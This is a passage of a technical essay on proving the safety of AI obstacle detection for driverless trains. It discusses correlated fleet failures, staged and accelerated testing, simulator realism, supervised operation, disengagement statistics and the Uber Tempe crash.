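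Requiring "identical" conditions is therefore too strict for a target of 1% per encounter and about right for the highest integrity levels. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* rejects relaxing the conditions in return for lower confidence, because software behaves so discontinuously. The bound shows that this is too sweeping. Behaviour can jump between neighbouring inputs, but the overall failure rate can change no more than the mix of inputs does. Knowing δ is the harder problem, since the developer would have put it at zero before the assessors brought in the jammer.

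### Five hundred trains in one storm

The calculation also assumes that one train's failures are independent of another's. The railway can pool the hours because every train runs the same model, and sharing a model doesn't in itself violate this assumption. But the assumption can fail when an unusual situation, such as a snowstorm, affects many trains at once, because 500 copies of one network may all fail in the same way, while 500 human drivers would react differently from one another.

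Survey researchers have a rule for a similar problem. If they interview several people in each household, the answers resemble one another, so 1,000 interviews carry less information than 1,000 people chosen separately. The rule divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of people in each group and r is the correlation between two members of the same group. For the fleet, a group can be all the trains running in the same hour, so m is 500. With r at 0.01, which is an illustration and not a measurement, the divisor is 5.99. The fleet's 2.5 million hours then carry the weight of roughly 420,000.

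For rare failures, r is roughly the chance that any given other train also fails in an hour when one train has failed. If r is 0.01, one failure would come with about five more among the other 499 trains. That is high for missed obstacles, because a train can only miss an obstacle if it meets one, and the chance of that in any given hour is normally 1 in 5,000. To reach 0.01, a storm would have to make obstacles 50 times as common and keep every detector from seeing any of them, and nearly all misses would have to happen in such storms. False alarms don't need an obstacle, so their correlation could easily be higher.

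The rule is only an approximation here because it was designed for estimating averages from groups of similar size, and a storm can last longer than an hour. If one lasted ten hours and linked all 5,000 train-hours equally strongly, the year's record would provide only as much evidence as about 49,000 hours.

Even so, the rule shows why adding trains eventually helps very little. With r at 0.01, 500 trains running for an hour count as about 83 independent train-hours, 1,000 trains count as about 91, and no fleet could exceed 100. Erskine and Milburn expect the rate of progress to depend heavily on the number of vehicles, but past a certain point the railway would learn more by running the same trains through another winter than by adding trains.

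If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a growing failure-free record can eventually make the assessor less confident. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found this in some cases using conservative Bayesian inference, a method that finds the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated prior beliefs and the record.

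In a simplified example, an assessor is 95% sure that the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, with each miss independent of the others. The assessor gives the other 5% to the possibility that every encounter in a trial has the same outcome, with all successes and all misses equally likely. After 100 clean encounters, confidence in a good detector with independent misses rises to 97%. After 1,000 it has fallen to 93%, and after 3,000 to 65%, because a detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 should have missed about three by then. The fall would be smaller if the assessor had also allowed for a detector that almost never misses, so the result depends heavily on which possibilities the assessor considered at the start.

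### Johnson's four limits

Erskine and Milburn summarise Johnson's doubts about risk assessment as four limits, each described in only a few words: determinism (predicting the outcome), induction (bottom-up reasoning), deduction (top-down reasoning) and context (influences). They give these as reasons existing methods are insufficient for AI, but their own explanation, that complex systems have too many unknowns, also applies to conventional software.

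The limit of determinism applies about equally to learned and conventional software, since a network with frozen weights is about as deterministic as a signalling computer. Learned systems have a special problem only if they keep learning in service.

Context is a problem for both conventional and learned software. The software that failed when the assessors jammed GPS was not a learned system, as far as Ladkin and Littlewood describe it. An open railway presents any detector with the same animals, weather and trespassers, however engineers build it. But a conventional programmer chooses which inputs the program uses, even if unintended dependencies sometimes occur. A network learns which cues to use from its training data, so hidden dependencies are likely to be more common in learned systems.

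Judging any software by its operating record relies on induction, but judging a learned detector this way relies on it twice. The network generalises from its training examples to the real railway, and the assessor generalises from the operating record to future service. Johnson (2018), in *Identifying the Major Safety Concerns from Machine Learning*, another student brief, asks how anyone can be sure that the training set is sufficient for less constrained surroundings. An operating record helps answer this question because it shows how the network performed in situations that its developers didn't choose.

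Learned systems differ most clearly from conventional ones in what engineers can prove about them by deduction. Engineers can sometimes prove from the specification and the code that a door controller never opens the doors while the train is moving. They can't prove that a detector finds every person, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a person looks like. They can still prove narrower properties, such as that the detector always produces an answer within 200 milliseconds, but the answer may be wrong.

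## Training and testing in extreme conditions

The fleet of 500 trains would meet an obstacle in falling snow only about once every two years on average. Engineers can stage such an encounter in an afternoon, which is the appeal of the first two phases of Erskine and Milburn's plan, carried out before the system enters service. Erskine and Milburn give little detail about these phases, and researchers working on self-driving cars have developed most of the methods.

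### Choosing and staging the situations

Testers usually start from recorded driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 real cut-ins, in which one car moves into the lane just ahead of another. They defined each test case by the gap and the speed difference between the two cars when the car cutting in starts to move across, and from these calculated how hard the car behind has to brake. They classed a case as high-risk if it needs braking as hard as in the most severe 1% of recorded cut-ins, and as infeasible if no human driver in the recordings braked that hard. They discarded the trivial and infeasible cases and sampled the high-risk ones most densely.

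A railway also needs to discard test cases in which the train cannot stop in time. A train at 100 km/h takes several hundred metres to stop, so if someone steps out 50 metres ahead, it will hit them however well the detector works. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use "false rejection" for failing a system on such a test. They use "false acceptance" for passing a system on a test so easy that it does not have to adapt its behaviour, such as a green light that a car can drive through without changing speed.

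Engineers generate situations when they run out of recorded ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists several methods, including searching for the settings that bring a simulated encounter closest to a collision and asking a language model to write collision trajectories. The paper's own method uses real crash data, because a crash usually develops over time. For cases that exceed human limits, Erskine and Milburn suggest generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples and another tries to tell them from real ones.

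Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the Michigan study, ran track tests with a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low robotic platforms that a real car can drive over without damaging them. The platforms adjust their movement to produce the planned gap and speed. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases. The researchers meant only to show that the method works on a real car. Even if the cases were a random sample, ten passes would only rule out a failure probability above 26%, with 95% confidence.

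Engineers can retrain the system on the kinds of scenes it gets wrong. For example, if a detector misses people in 40 of 200 foggy scenes, they can generate several thousand more foggy scenes and retrain it on those. However, if half the training images contain an obstacle, the network will tend to report obstacles that aren't there, and may then brake too often on a line that is nearly always clear. Engineers can raise the detection threshold to compensate, but that brings back some of the misses.

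### Keeping the test scenarios apart

A detector may pass a test because it memorised the scene in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) lists "independence of datasets" among the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800. Dividing images at random between training and test sets doesn't make the sets independent, because a camera records dozens of nearly identical frames of the same person in the same fog. Engineers should divide real recordings by place and day, and simulated ones by the digital models and settings used to generate them.

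Test scenarios also lose value with use. The Michigan team found that Autoware, an open-source driving system, sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in. The team reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. The test was useful, but repeating it would only check the repair.

Choosing between versions causes a similar problem even if nobody trains on the test set. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss. If engineers try 20 equally poor versions on fresh random samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. They might then release that version in good faith, even though it passed by luck.

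Liu and colleagues randomised the traffic on every lap of their simulated course, partly to prevent developers from gaming the test. A railway could also have an independent assessor keep a set of scenarios hidden from developers and use it once for each release. Random scenes from one simulator still share that simulator's peculiarities, so the hidden set should include real recordings.

### Why passes don't count as service hours

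Suppose the detector passes 300 staged tests with an obstacle in fog, each lasting 30 seconds. Together, the tests add only 2.5 hours to the fleet's 2.5 million hours a year.

Passing 300 staged tests with obstacles in fog is not equivalent to 30 million failure-free hours of service, even if a train meets an obstacle in fog only once in 100,000 hours and would need 30 million hours to meet 300. At one obstacle per 5,000 hours across all conditions, those hours would also include about 5,700 obstacles in other conditions, and the staged tests include none of them. The tests alone therefore can't show a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, as 30 million failure-free hours of service would.

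The passes do provide evidence about one class of situations. The risk from a class is its frequency times the failure probability within it:

dangerous failures per hour from the class = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

If the true probability of failing a test is q, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound on q, which is roughly 3/n, or 0.01 for 300 passes. Fog with an obstacle occurs 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so failures in these conditions could still add up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

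| Fog tests passed, no failures | Bound on failure probability | Bound on failures per hour from this class | Years for the fleet to meet as many in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

So staged tests can save more than a century of waiting, if two assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the railway knows how often foggy encounters occur. If it counted 25 in the fleet's first year, the true average could be as high as 35 a year at 95% confidence, which raises the bound for 300 passes only modestly, from 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. But if the railway relied on the detector to count the encounters, the count would leave out those the detector missed.

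The other assumption is that the staged tests represent real obstacles in fog. Suppose all 300 tests used a standing adult, but one real encounter in ten involves a fallen tree. In the worst case, the detector misses every tree. The bound on the failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109, so the failure rate could be as high as 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A few dozen successful tests with trees would reduce that figure a lot, whereas more tests with a standing adult would barely change it.

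The railway also has to add up the failure rates of all the classes. Twenty classes that each reach 10⁻⁸ failures per hour could together produce 2 × 10⁻⁷, and this sum leaves out any situation that nobody has listed.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems in critical situations that were deliberately not chosen to be representative. The results differed significantly from the same systems' results on the Carla Leaderboard, a benchmark of longer simulated drives. The two methods measure different things, and a critical test can contribute to a risk estimate only when combined with how often the tested situation occurs.

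### Can one pass stand for its neighbours?

To infer more from each passed test, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in the companion paper, *Part I*, that a car which passes one cut-in will very probably pass similar ones. They define a neighbourhood around each passed case, smaller for harder cases, and keep adding cases until the passes support a chosen level of confidence. They use the result to certify a skill and do not estimate a crash rate from it.

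Li and colleagues' results count against this kind of assumption. They tested eight open autopilots for what they call rationality, meaning that a system that passes a hard test also passes easier ones of the same type. They also tested for determinacy, meaning that a system that can complete a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties. This is the same sensitivity to small changes described in the previous section, but at the level of a whole vehicle.

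The Michigan results also show that pass rates can differ between versions of the same study. In the 2025 version, Autoware collided in 14 of 46 cut-in cases. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 version, it passed all 36. The method of choosing cases had changed and the software may have changed too, so it is hard to say which result describes Autoware better. For a railway, it is safer to draw cases at random within each class and claim only what the binomial calculation supports.

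### Accelerated testing, step by step

Weighting by class works when there are a few clear classes. Traffic is harder to divide up, because danger arises from many small movements by several vehicles. Researchers therefore use importance sampling, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes as sampling from a distribution that overrepresents the rare event. For a self-driving car, it works like this:

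1. Engineers build a simulation of ordinary traffic from recorded driving, so that each manoeuvre by another car has a realistic probability.
2. At each moment, the program scores every manoeuvre that a nearby car could make. The score is the probability of the manoeuvre times the estimated chance that it causes a crash.
3. The program makes the highest-scoring car much more likely to do something dangerous, and leaves the other cars alone.
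4. The system under test drives through this traffic, and the program records every crash.
5. The program multiplies each crash by a weight, which is the probability of those manoeuvres in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in the test.
6. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of runs, estimates the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one ordinary run in 10,000, and the program raises that to one in 10. Each crash after such a cut-in then has a weight of 0.001. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in such a crash, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. The fog calculation gives the same answer, because the car crashed in 20 of about 100 cut-ins, and 0.2 × 1/10,000 is 2 in 100,000.

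The estimate is unbiased only if the test traffic can produce every situation in which ordinary traffic could cause a crash. If the program never includes a cyclist riding the wrong way, the estimate omits crashes involving such cyclists, and no one can tell from the result that they are missing.

The score in step 2 is also limited because Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead of the system under test. If a learned system fails in a situation that any human would handle, such as a pedestrian in a wall-coloured coat, the score does not lead the program to make that situation more common, so testing for such failures is hardly faster than ordinary simulation. They also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A high share is unsurprising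 because most driving is ordinary, but it is a good reason to test ordinary conditions as well as extreme ones.

### The dense reinforcement learning experiment

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2023 as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous. The network learns by trial and error, which is difficult when almost nothing dangerous happens, so they deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In a related task, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

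When the car is tested in ordinary traffic, estimating its crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes. In the basic simulation, the car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million tests, so 30 crashes would need about 190 million tests.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
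| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual cars. The speed-ups for these track tests were calculated, because nobody drove the 25 million ordinary tests used for comparison. The simulated comparison is stronger because 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic were also run. Those would have produced about 37 crashes, compared with about 10,000 in 3.15 million accelerated tests. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment.

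Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the accelerated tests have the same expected result as their simulation of ordinary traffic. The method reaches that result about a thousand times faster, but it can't show that the simulation is accurate. They varied only traffic and road layout, leaving weather for later work, so the experiment provides no evidence about the fog example.

More recent work applies the method to other systems. From about 3,500 accelerated laps, the Michigan team estimated that Autoware crashes 3 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Autoware also failed 8 of 14 skill tests and hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. Accelerated testing is hardly necessary at that crash rate, since ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. A system that rarely fails is a better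 test of the method. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two accelerated testing techniques found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system, while plain random simulation found none.

Autoware's estimated crash rate also depends heavily on the test set-up. The 21 million ordinary tests that Feng and colleagues calculated for the urban track imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. In the later study, the rate on the same site was 3 crashes per 1,000 miles. The difference is far too large to be explained by the length of a lap. The studies used different releases of Autoware and modelled the traffic differently. An assessor who saw only one of them would have little idea how uncertain the crash rate is.

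### How far simulation matches the road

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. If driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, real failures never appear and engineers get false confidence. If the simulator has faults, it produces false alarms, and engineers spend time fixing problems that don't exist on the road. They mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor realism and safety outcomes, and even those don't establish which discrepancies change whether a system passes a test.

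*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared matched tests of a small model car in four setups: full simulation, the real car receiving simulated images, the real car with virtual obstacles inserted into its camera images, and everything real. Differences in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved, and the setup using real camera images came closest to the fully real tests. The tests took place on indoor tracks with a toy-sized car, so the result may not carry over to a train, but it suggests that a railway should prioritise real camera footage over a perfect model of the brakes.

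Liu and colleagues, the Michigan team, compared their simulator's crash rate with police-reported crashes. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times. The close match is weaker evidence of realism because the team had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to reproduce real crash statistics. It also concerns only the behaviour of traffic, so it provides no evidence that a simulated camera image of a person in fog looks like a real one. The team's tests covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather.

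An imperfect simulator can still be useful if its errors are consistent. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs real drives with simulated copies of the same drives. If the copies turn out easier than the simulator's average over many more runs, the real drives were probably easier than average too, and the estimate can allow for that:

estimate = real average − b × (simulated average of the paired drives − simulated average of all drives)

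The factor b depends on how closely the simulated and real results are correlated. For the closest distance to another object at intersections, 138 real drives combined with simulation gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone would have. Distances vary from drive to drive, so this correlation is easy to measure. But a railway would have very few real cases of missed obstacles with which to check whether the simulator fails in the same places.

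### Measuring how representative a scenario set is

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare a set of test scenarios with the conditions that a vehicle will meet in service. They divide conditions into categories, such as clear weather on an urban road at night, and calculate the total variation distance:

D = ½ × Σ |share of the category in the tests − share in service|

D is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It equals δ in the previous section, the share of encounters that differ from the record, so it also limits how far the overall failure rate can change if behaviour within each category stays the same. Because the shares in service aren't known exactly, D is estimated from observed counts and a range of prior beliefs, and reported as an interval.

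Their example has 32 categories and 1,600 artificial scenarios, with extra weight on bad weather, night and other difficult conditions. They report a D of between 0.1% and 0.5% and call the set highly representative. That D seems far too low. From the probabilities and weights they list, I calculate that the extra weight alone moves about 11% of the scenarios away from the assumed service conditions. They probably used the scenario set's own counts as the observations from service, and so largely compared the set with itself. The method could still work with counts from real operation.

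A large D between categories does little harm if the railway weights its results by how often each category occurs in operation. If a third of the tests take place in fog but only one in 20 real encounters does, the frequency in the formula corrects for the difference. The weights can't correct for differences within a category, however. If the staged fog is thinner than real fog, or every dummy stands upright, the failure probability for fog can be badly wrong even when D is zero. Finer categories would help but would require more tests, since each new category needs about 300 passes of its own to reach the same 1% bound.

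## Operating under a human supervisor

Staged tests can only include situations somebody anticipated, so engineers eventually have to test the detector on the real railway, with a person ready to correct it. They can do this in four steps. At first the AI runs in the background while a human drives. It then drives with a trained supervisor in the cab, later with a supervisor at a remote desk, and finally without a supervisor.

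Erskine and Milburn describe similar steps in their levels of automation for open railways. Level D has a driver present, Level E has a remote driver available, and Level F has neither. They expected Level E to appear in the mid-2020s and Level F to be common by the mid-2030s. Unfortunately, they leave out silent running, the only stage on the open railway that gathers evidence without exposing anyone to the AI's mistakes.

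### Silent running

In silent running, which car makers often call shadow mode, a human drives as usual. The detector receives the live camera images and logs what it would have reported, but it has no connection to the brakes. Staff then compare its log with the driver's log.

Suppose the drivers of the 500 trains log 480 obstacles in a year, the detector logs 470, and 460 appear in both logs. The detector missed 20 of the drivers' 480, or about 4%, which is well above the 1% that Zeller's project allowed. The drivers missed 10 that the detector found. Biologists use two overlapping counts like these to estimate the size of an animal population:

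total ≈ drivers' count × detector's count ÷ count in both

This gives about 490.4 obstacles. The two logs together contain 490, which would mean that almost nothing escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that drivers and detectors miss things independently, which is as doubtful here as it was for Haxthausen and colleagues' two channels.

Silent running can't show what happens after the AI acts. If the AI would have braked and the driver didn't, the train continues at full speed, and the cameras then record a journey the AI would not have made. This limitation is serious for a car, which has to interact with other traffic, but it matters less for an obstacle detector on a train, because the train can only go faster or slower along the same rails.

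Before giving the AI control, the railway should freeze the software version, set the miss and false alarm rates it will accept, and explain why the detector missed each obstacle that a driver saw.

### Handing over the controls

California requires developers of self-driving cars to test with a safety driver, then without a driver, before starting commercial service, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's regulations define a test driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the surroundings, supervises the system and is capable of taking over.

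This stage shows what silent running can't, such as whether the AI brakes early enough and how people at a level crossing react to it. It also makes the supervisor part of the safety case. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) set three conditions for a credible case. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, the supervisor must handle the AI's failures adequately, and the failures must be of a kind and frequency that a human can supervise.

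The safety case needs separate evidence that the takeover control works. Koopman, Kane and Black warn against wiring the "big red button" only into the AI's computer, because a fault in that computer could then stop the supervisor from taking over.

### How a good supervisor hides failures

Suppose the trial produces one accident in 10 million hours, and the supervisors catch 99% of the AI's dangerous errors. If every error they don't catch causes an accident, then:

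accidents per hour = dangerous errors per hour × share not caught

The accident rate of one in 10 million hours is therefore 1% of the AI's dangerous error rate, so the AI makes a dangerous error about once in 100,000 hours. The 500 trains run 2.5 million hours a year, which gives about 25 dangerous errors a year. The fleet has one accident every four years with supervisors and would have about one a fortnight without them. The supervised record is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, while the AI alone is at the weakest end of SIL 1.

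The answer also depends heavily on the supervisors' catch rate:

| Dangerous errors caught | Accident rate without supervisors | Accidents per year across 500 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | one per 1 million hours | 2.5 |
| 99% | one per 100,000 hours | 25 |
| 99.9% | one per 10,000 hours | 250 |

All three rows have the same supervised record of one accident in 10 million hours, so the AI must be worse in the rows where the supervisors are better.

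The railway could try to measure the catch rate by staging errors on a test track or in a simulator. If supervisors caught all 300 of 300 staged errors, the railway would have 95% confidence that the catch rate in the test was above 99%. However, people who know they are in a test tend to pay more attention, so the rate in the sixth hour of an ordinary shift is probably lower.

### Recording and replaying every takeover

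Accidents are so rare under supervision that most of the useful evidence comes from takeovers. For each takeover, the railway needs the camera images from before and after, the AI's outputs and intended commands, and the exact time and force of the driver's braking. Engineers can then work out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

It is easier to judge whether a supervisor's takeover prevented a failure on a train than in a car. Suppose a train travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 0.8 m/s², so it needs about 480 metres to stop. The driver sees a person 600 metres ahead and brakes. The AI still had about 120 metres, or just over four seconds, to react. The slowing train passes through the same positions a little later than it would have without braking, so engineers can run the detector on the images recorded there. If the detector reports the person while the train is still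 at least 480 metres away, the takeover was precautionary. If it doesn't, the railway should count a dangerous failure, even though nobody was hurt.

Some takeovers will stay uncertain, for example because the driver sounded the horn and the person moved. The railway should report these separately. If 200 takeovers in a year include 160 precautionary, 25 necessary and 15 uncertain ones, the AI made between 25 and 40 dangerous errors, or up to one per 62,500 hours. This range excludes errors that the supervisor also missed and that ended harmlessly, so staff still need to review a sample of uneventful journeys.

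### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement occurs when the human takes over from the driving system or the system hands control back. Companies testing in California had to report disengagements for years, but the number per mile is not a reliable safety score.

The number of disengagements depends on much more than the software. With identical detectors, a supervisor who takes over if the train hasn't started braking 700 metres from an obstacle will record more disengagements than one who waits until 550 metres. A team will also record more if it tests on a line with many level crossings, while a supervisor who has fallen asleep will record none.

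Publishing the number of disengagements makes it a worse measure of safety, because a company can improve its figure by choosing quieter routes or telling supervisors to wait longer before intervening. Waiting longer makes the trial more dangerous. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* calls it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements per mile as an indicator of safety, partly because of these incentives.

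California used to require companies to report every deactivation of the driving system, including routine and precautionary ones, according to the California DMV. Under the new rule, companies report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They also report hard braking and vehicles that get stuck.

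This should remove a lot of noise, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the software might have noticed a second later, the company has to decide whether that was a system failure. A railway should keep the full list of takeovers and classify each one by replaying it.

### Fitting trends to disengagements

Reliability-growth models use the gaps between past failures to predict the next gap, on the assumption that engineers fix faults as they find them. One of the simplest is a power law:

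failures so far = a × milesᵇ

If b is below 1, failures become rarer as the fleet drives more miles. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a fleet has 100 failures in its first million miles and by then fails about once every 20,000 miles. After 4 million miles it has had 200 failures and fails about once every 40,000 miles.

Zhao and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight such models to 528 disengagements that the robotaxi company Waymo reported over 51 months. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random points within each month. They then compared each model's past forecasts with these data. If a model gives the next disengagement a 50% chance of coming within 7,000 miles, for instance, it should come that soon about half the time. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic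 or too pessimistic. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

They consider this useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough. A safety claim has to cover the software after its latest change, which may have broken the trend. If last week's update made the detector much worse at dusk, the model would keep forecasting 7,000 miles to the next failure until that failure occurred, however accurate its past forecasts had been. They also point out that better software probably makes supervisors worse at intervening, because it affects their trust and awareness, so disengagements could fall because supervisors miss problems.

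Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) later got less regular results from Waymo's data. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* covers cars that had a test driver and entered service in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022. For a group of these cars, disengagements caused by software rose at first, then fell significantly after about six months. A power law can only rise or only fall, so it fitted badly, and they ruled out using it for forecasts.

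Disengagements caused by perception, where the sensors failed to detect objects accurately, did not improve. Their rate per day levelled off after about 100 days, and their rate per mile rose at higher mileages, especially above 18,000 miles. This result is the more relevant one for an obstacle detector, but it doesn't prove that perception stopped improving, because Waymo may have moved its cars to harder streets and the data didn't include software versions. Still, a railway that combined software and perception disengagements into one total could easily mistake better software for better obstacle detection.

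### Whether supervisors keep watching

People are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of this from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Operators are less likely to detect a failure when the automation fails less often.

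In one experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers supervise an automatic monitoring system in 30-minute sessions while doing two other tasks by hand. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When supervising was the only task, volunteers detected failures well. Supervising for half an hour in a laboratory is very different from supervising for months in a cab, but the result is a good reason not to give a supervisor other work.

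Koopman and Osyk conclude that supervision becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and an alert supervisor catches 99.9% of them, leaving one accident per 100,000 hours. A later version makes a dangerous error every 10,000 hours. A supervisor who works 1,500 hours a year would see one every six or seven years and might catch only 80%, leaving one accident per 50,000 hours. Accidents would then be twice as frequent, even though the AI makes dangerous errors 100 times less often. These catch rates are invented, but they show why a railway shouldn't relax its checks on supervisors as the AI improves.

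Many trains already have a vigilance device, which stops the train if the driver doesn't respond to it. A response shows that the driver is awake but not that they are watching the track.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", each time ignoring her previous positions. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never correctly predicted her path.

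The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to use emergency braking only to reduce the force of an impact.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, at one point for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Earlier in the trip, she had taken over and logged the disengagement correctly.

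The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. It then switched to one, who also had to label events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, and although managers rarely checked the videos, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

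Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which is the most worrying figure for anyone planning a proven-in-use argument. Operators said they met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, but the software still couldn't anticipate such a crossing. This known weakness persisted through a long period of supervised driving on one route, probably in part because human operators could deal with it.

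The one-second delay also makes a supervised record harder to reuse. Uber built the delay partly to give a human time to act, so it would make little sense in a driverless car, but removing it changes the system that was tested. The railway would have the same problem with any function that waits for the driver.

The car's original emergency braking was inactive while Uber's system drove. After the crash, Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are a best case. Simulating many variations is also a good way to replay a takeover.

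When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again used two people per car. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and drivers could spend at most four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two.

### Remote supervision, then none

A remote supervisor can help a stopped train, but is unlikely to save someone the detector has missed. If a train's detector reports nothing, a person watching several trains has no reason to look at that one. Even a person watching a single train faces delays in the video and the radio link, and at 100 km/h a train travels 28 metres in each second of delay. For missed obstacles, the railway should therefore assume that supervision ends when the driver leaves the cab, and should complete its evidence on misses by then.

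The remote stage does provide evidence on how often trains request help, how long they block the line, and what happens when the connection fails. A failed connection can affect many vehicles at once. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise robotaxis that had all lost contact with their control centre.

Remote staff also need the right knowledge. In California, remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a driving licence, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Rail operators would probably have to require more. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British rail industry, two of whom said that learning a new route takes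 several weeks, and sometimes months, of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A remote driver would need to know every route they cover.

Before also removing the remote supervisor, the railway should have shown that trains can stop safely and recover without help. California requires a safety case and, in each phase, 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. Completing 50,000 miles without a crash would only exclude crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Jäger and colleagues cite a rate of one crash per 15,400 miles for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and one per 85,000 miles for crashes with a meaningful risk of injury. The required mileage therefore provides very little evidence about injuries, and the safety case has to provide the rest.

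### Cars supervised by their owners

Millions of drivers already supervise automation in their own cars. In these Level 2 systems, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch constantly. Owners don't get the three-week training course that Uber gave its operators, and no employer checks whether they are watching.

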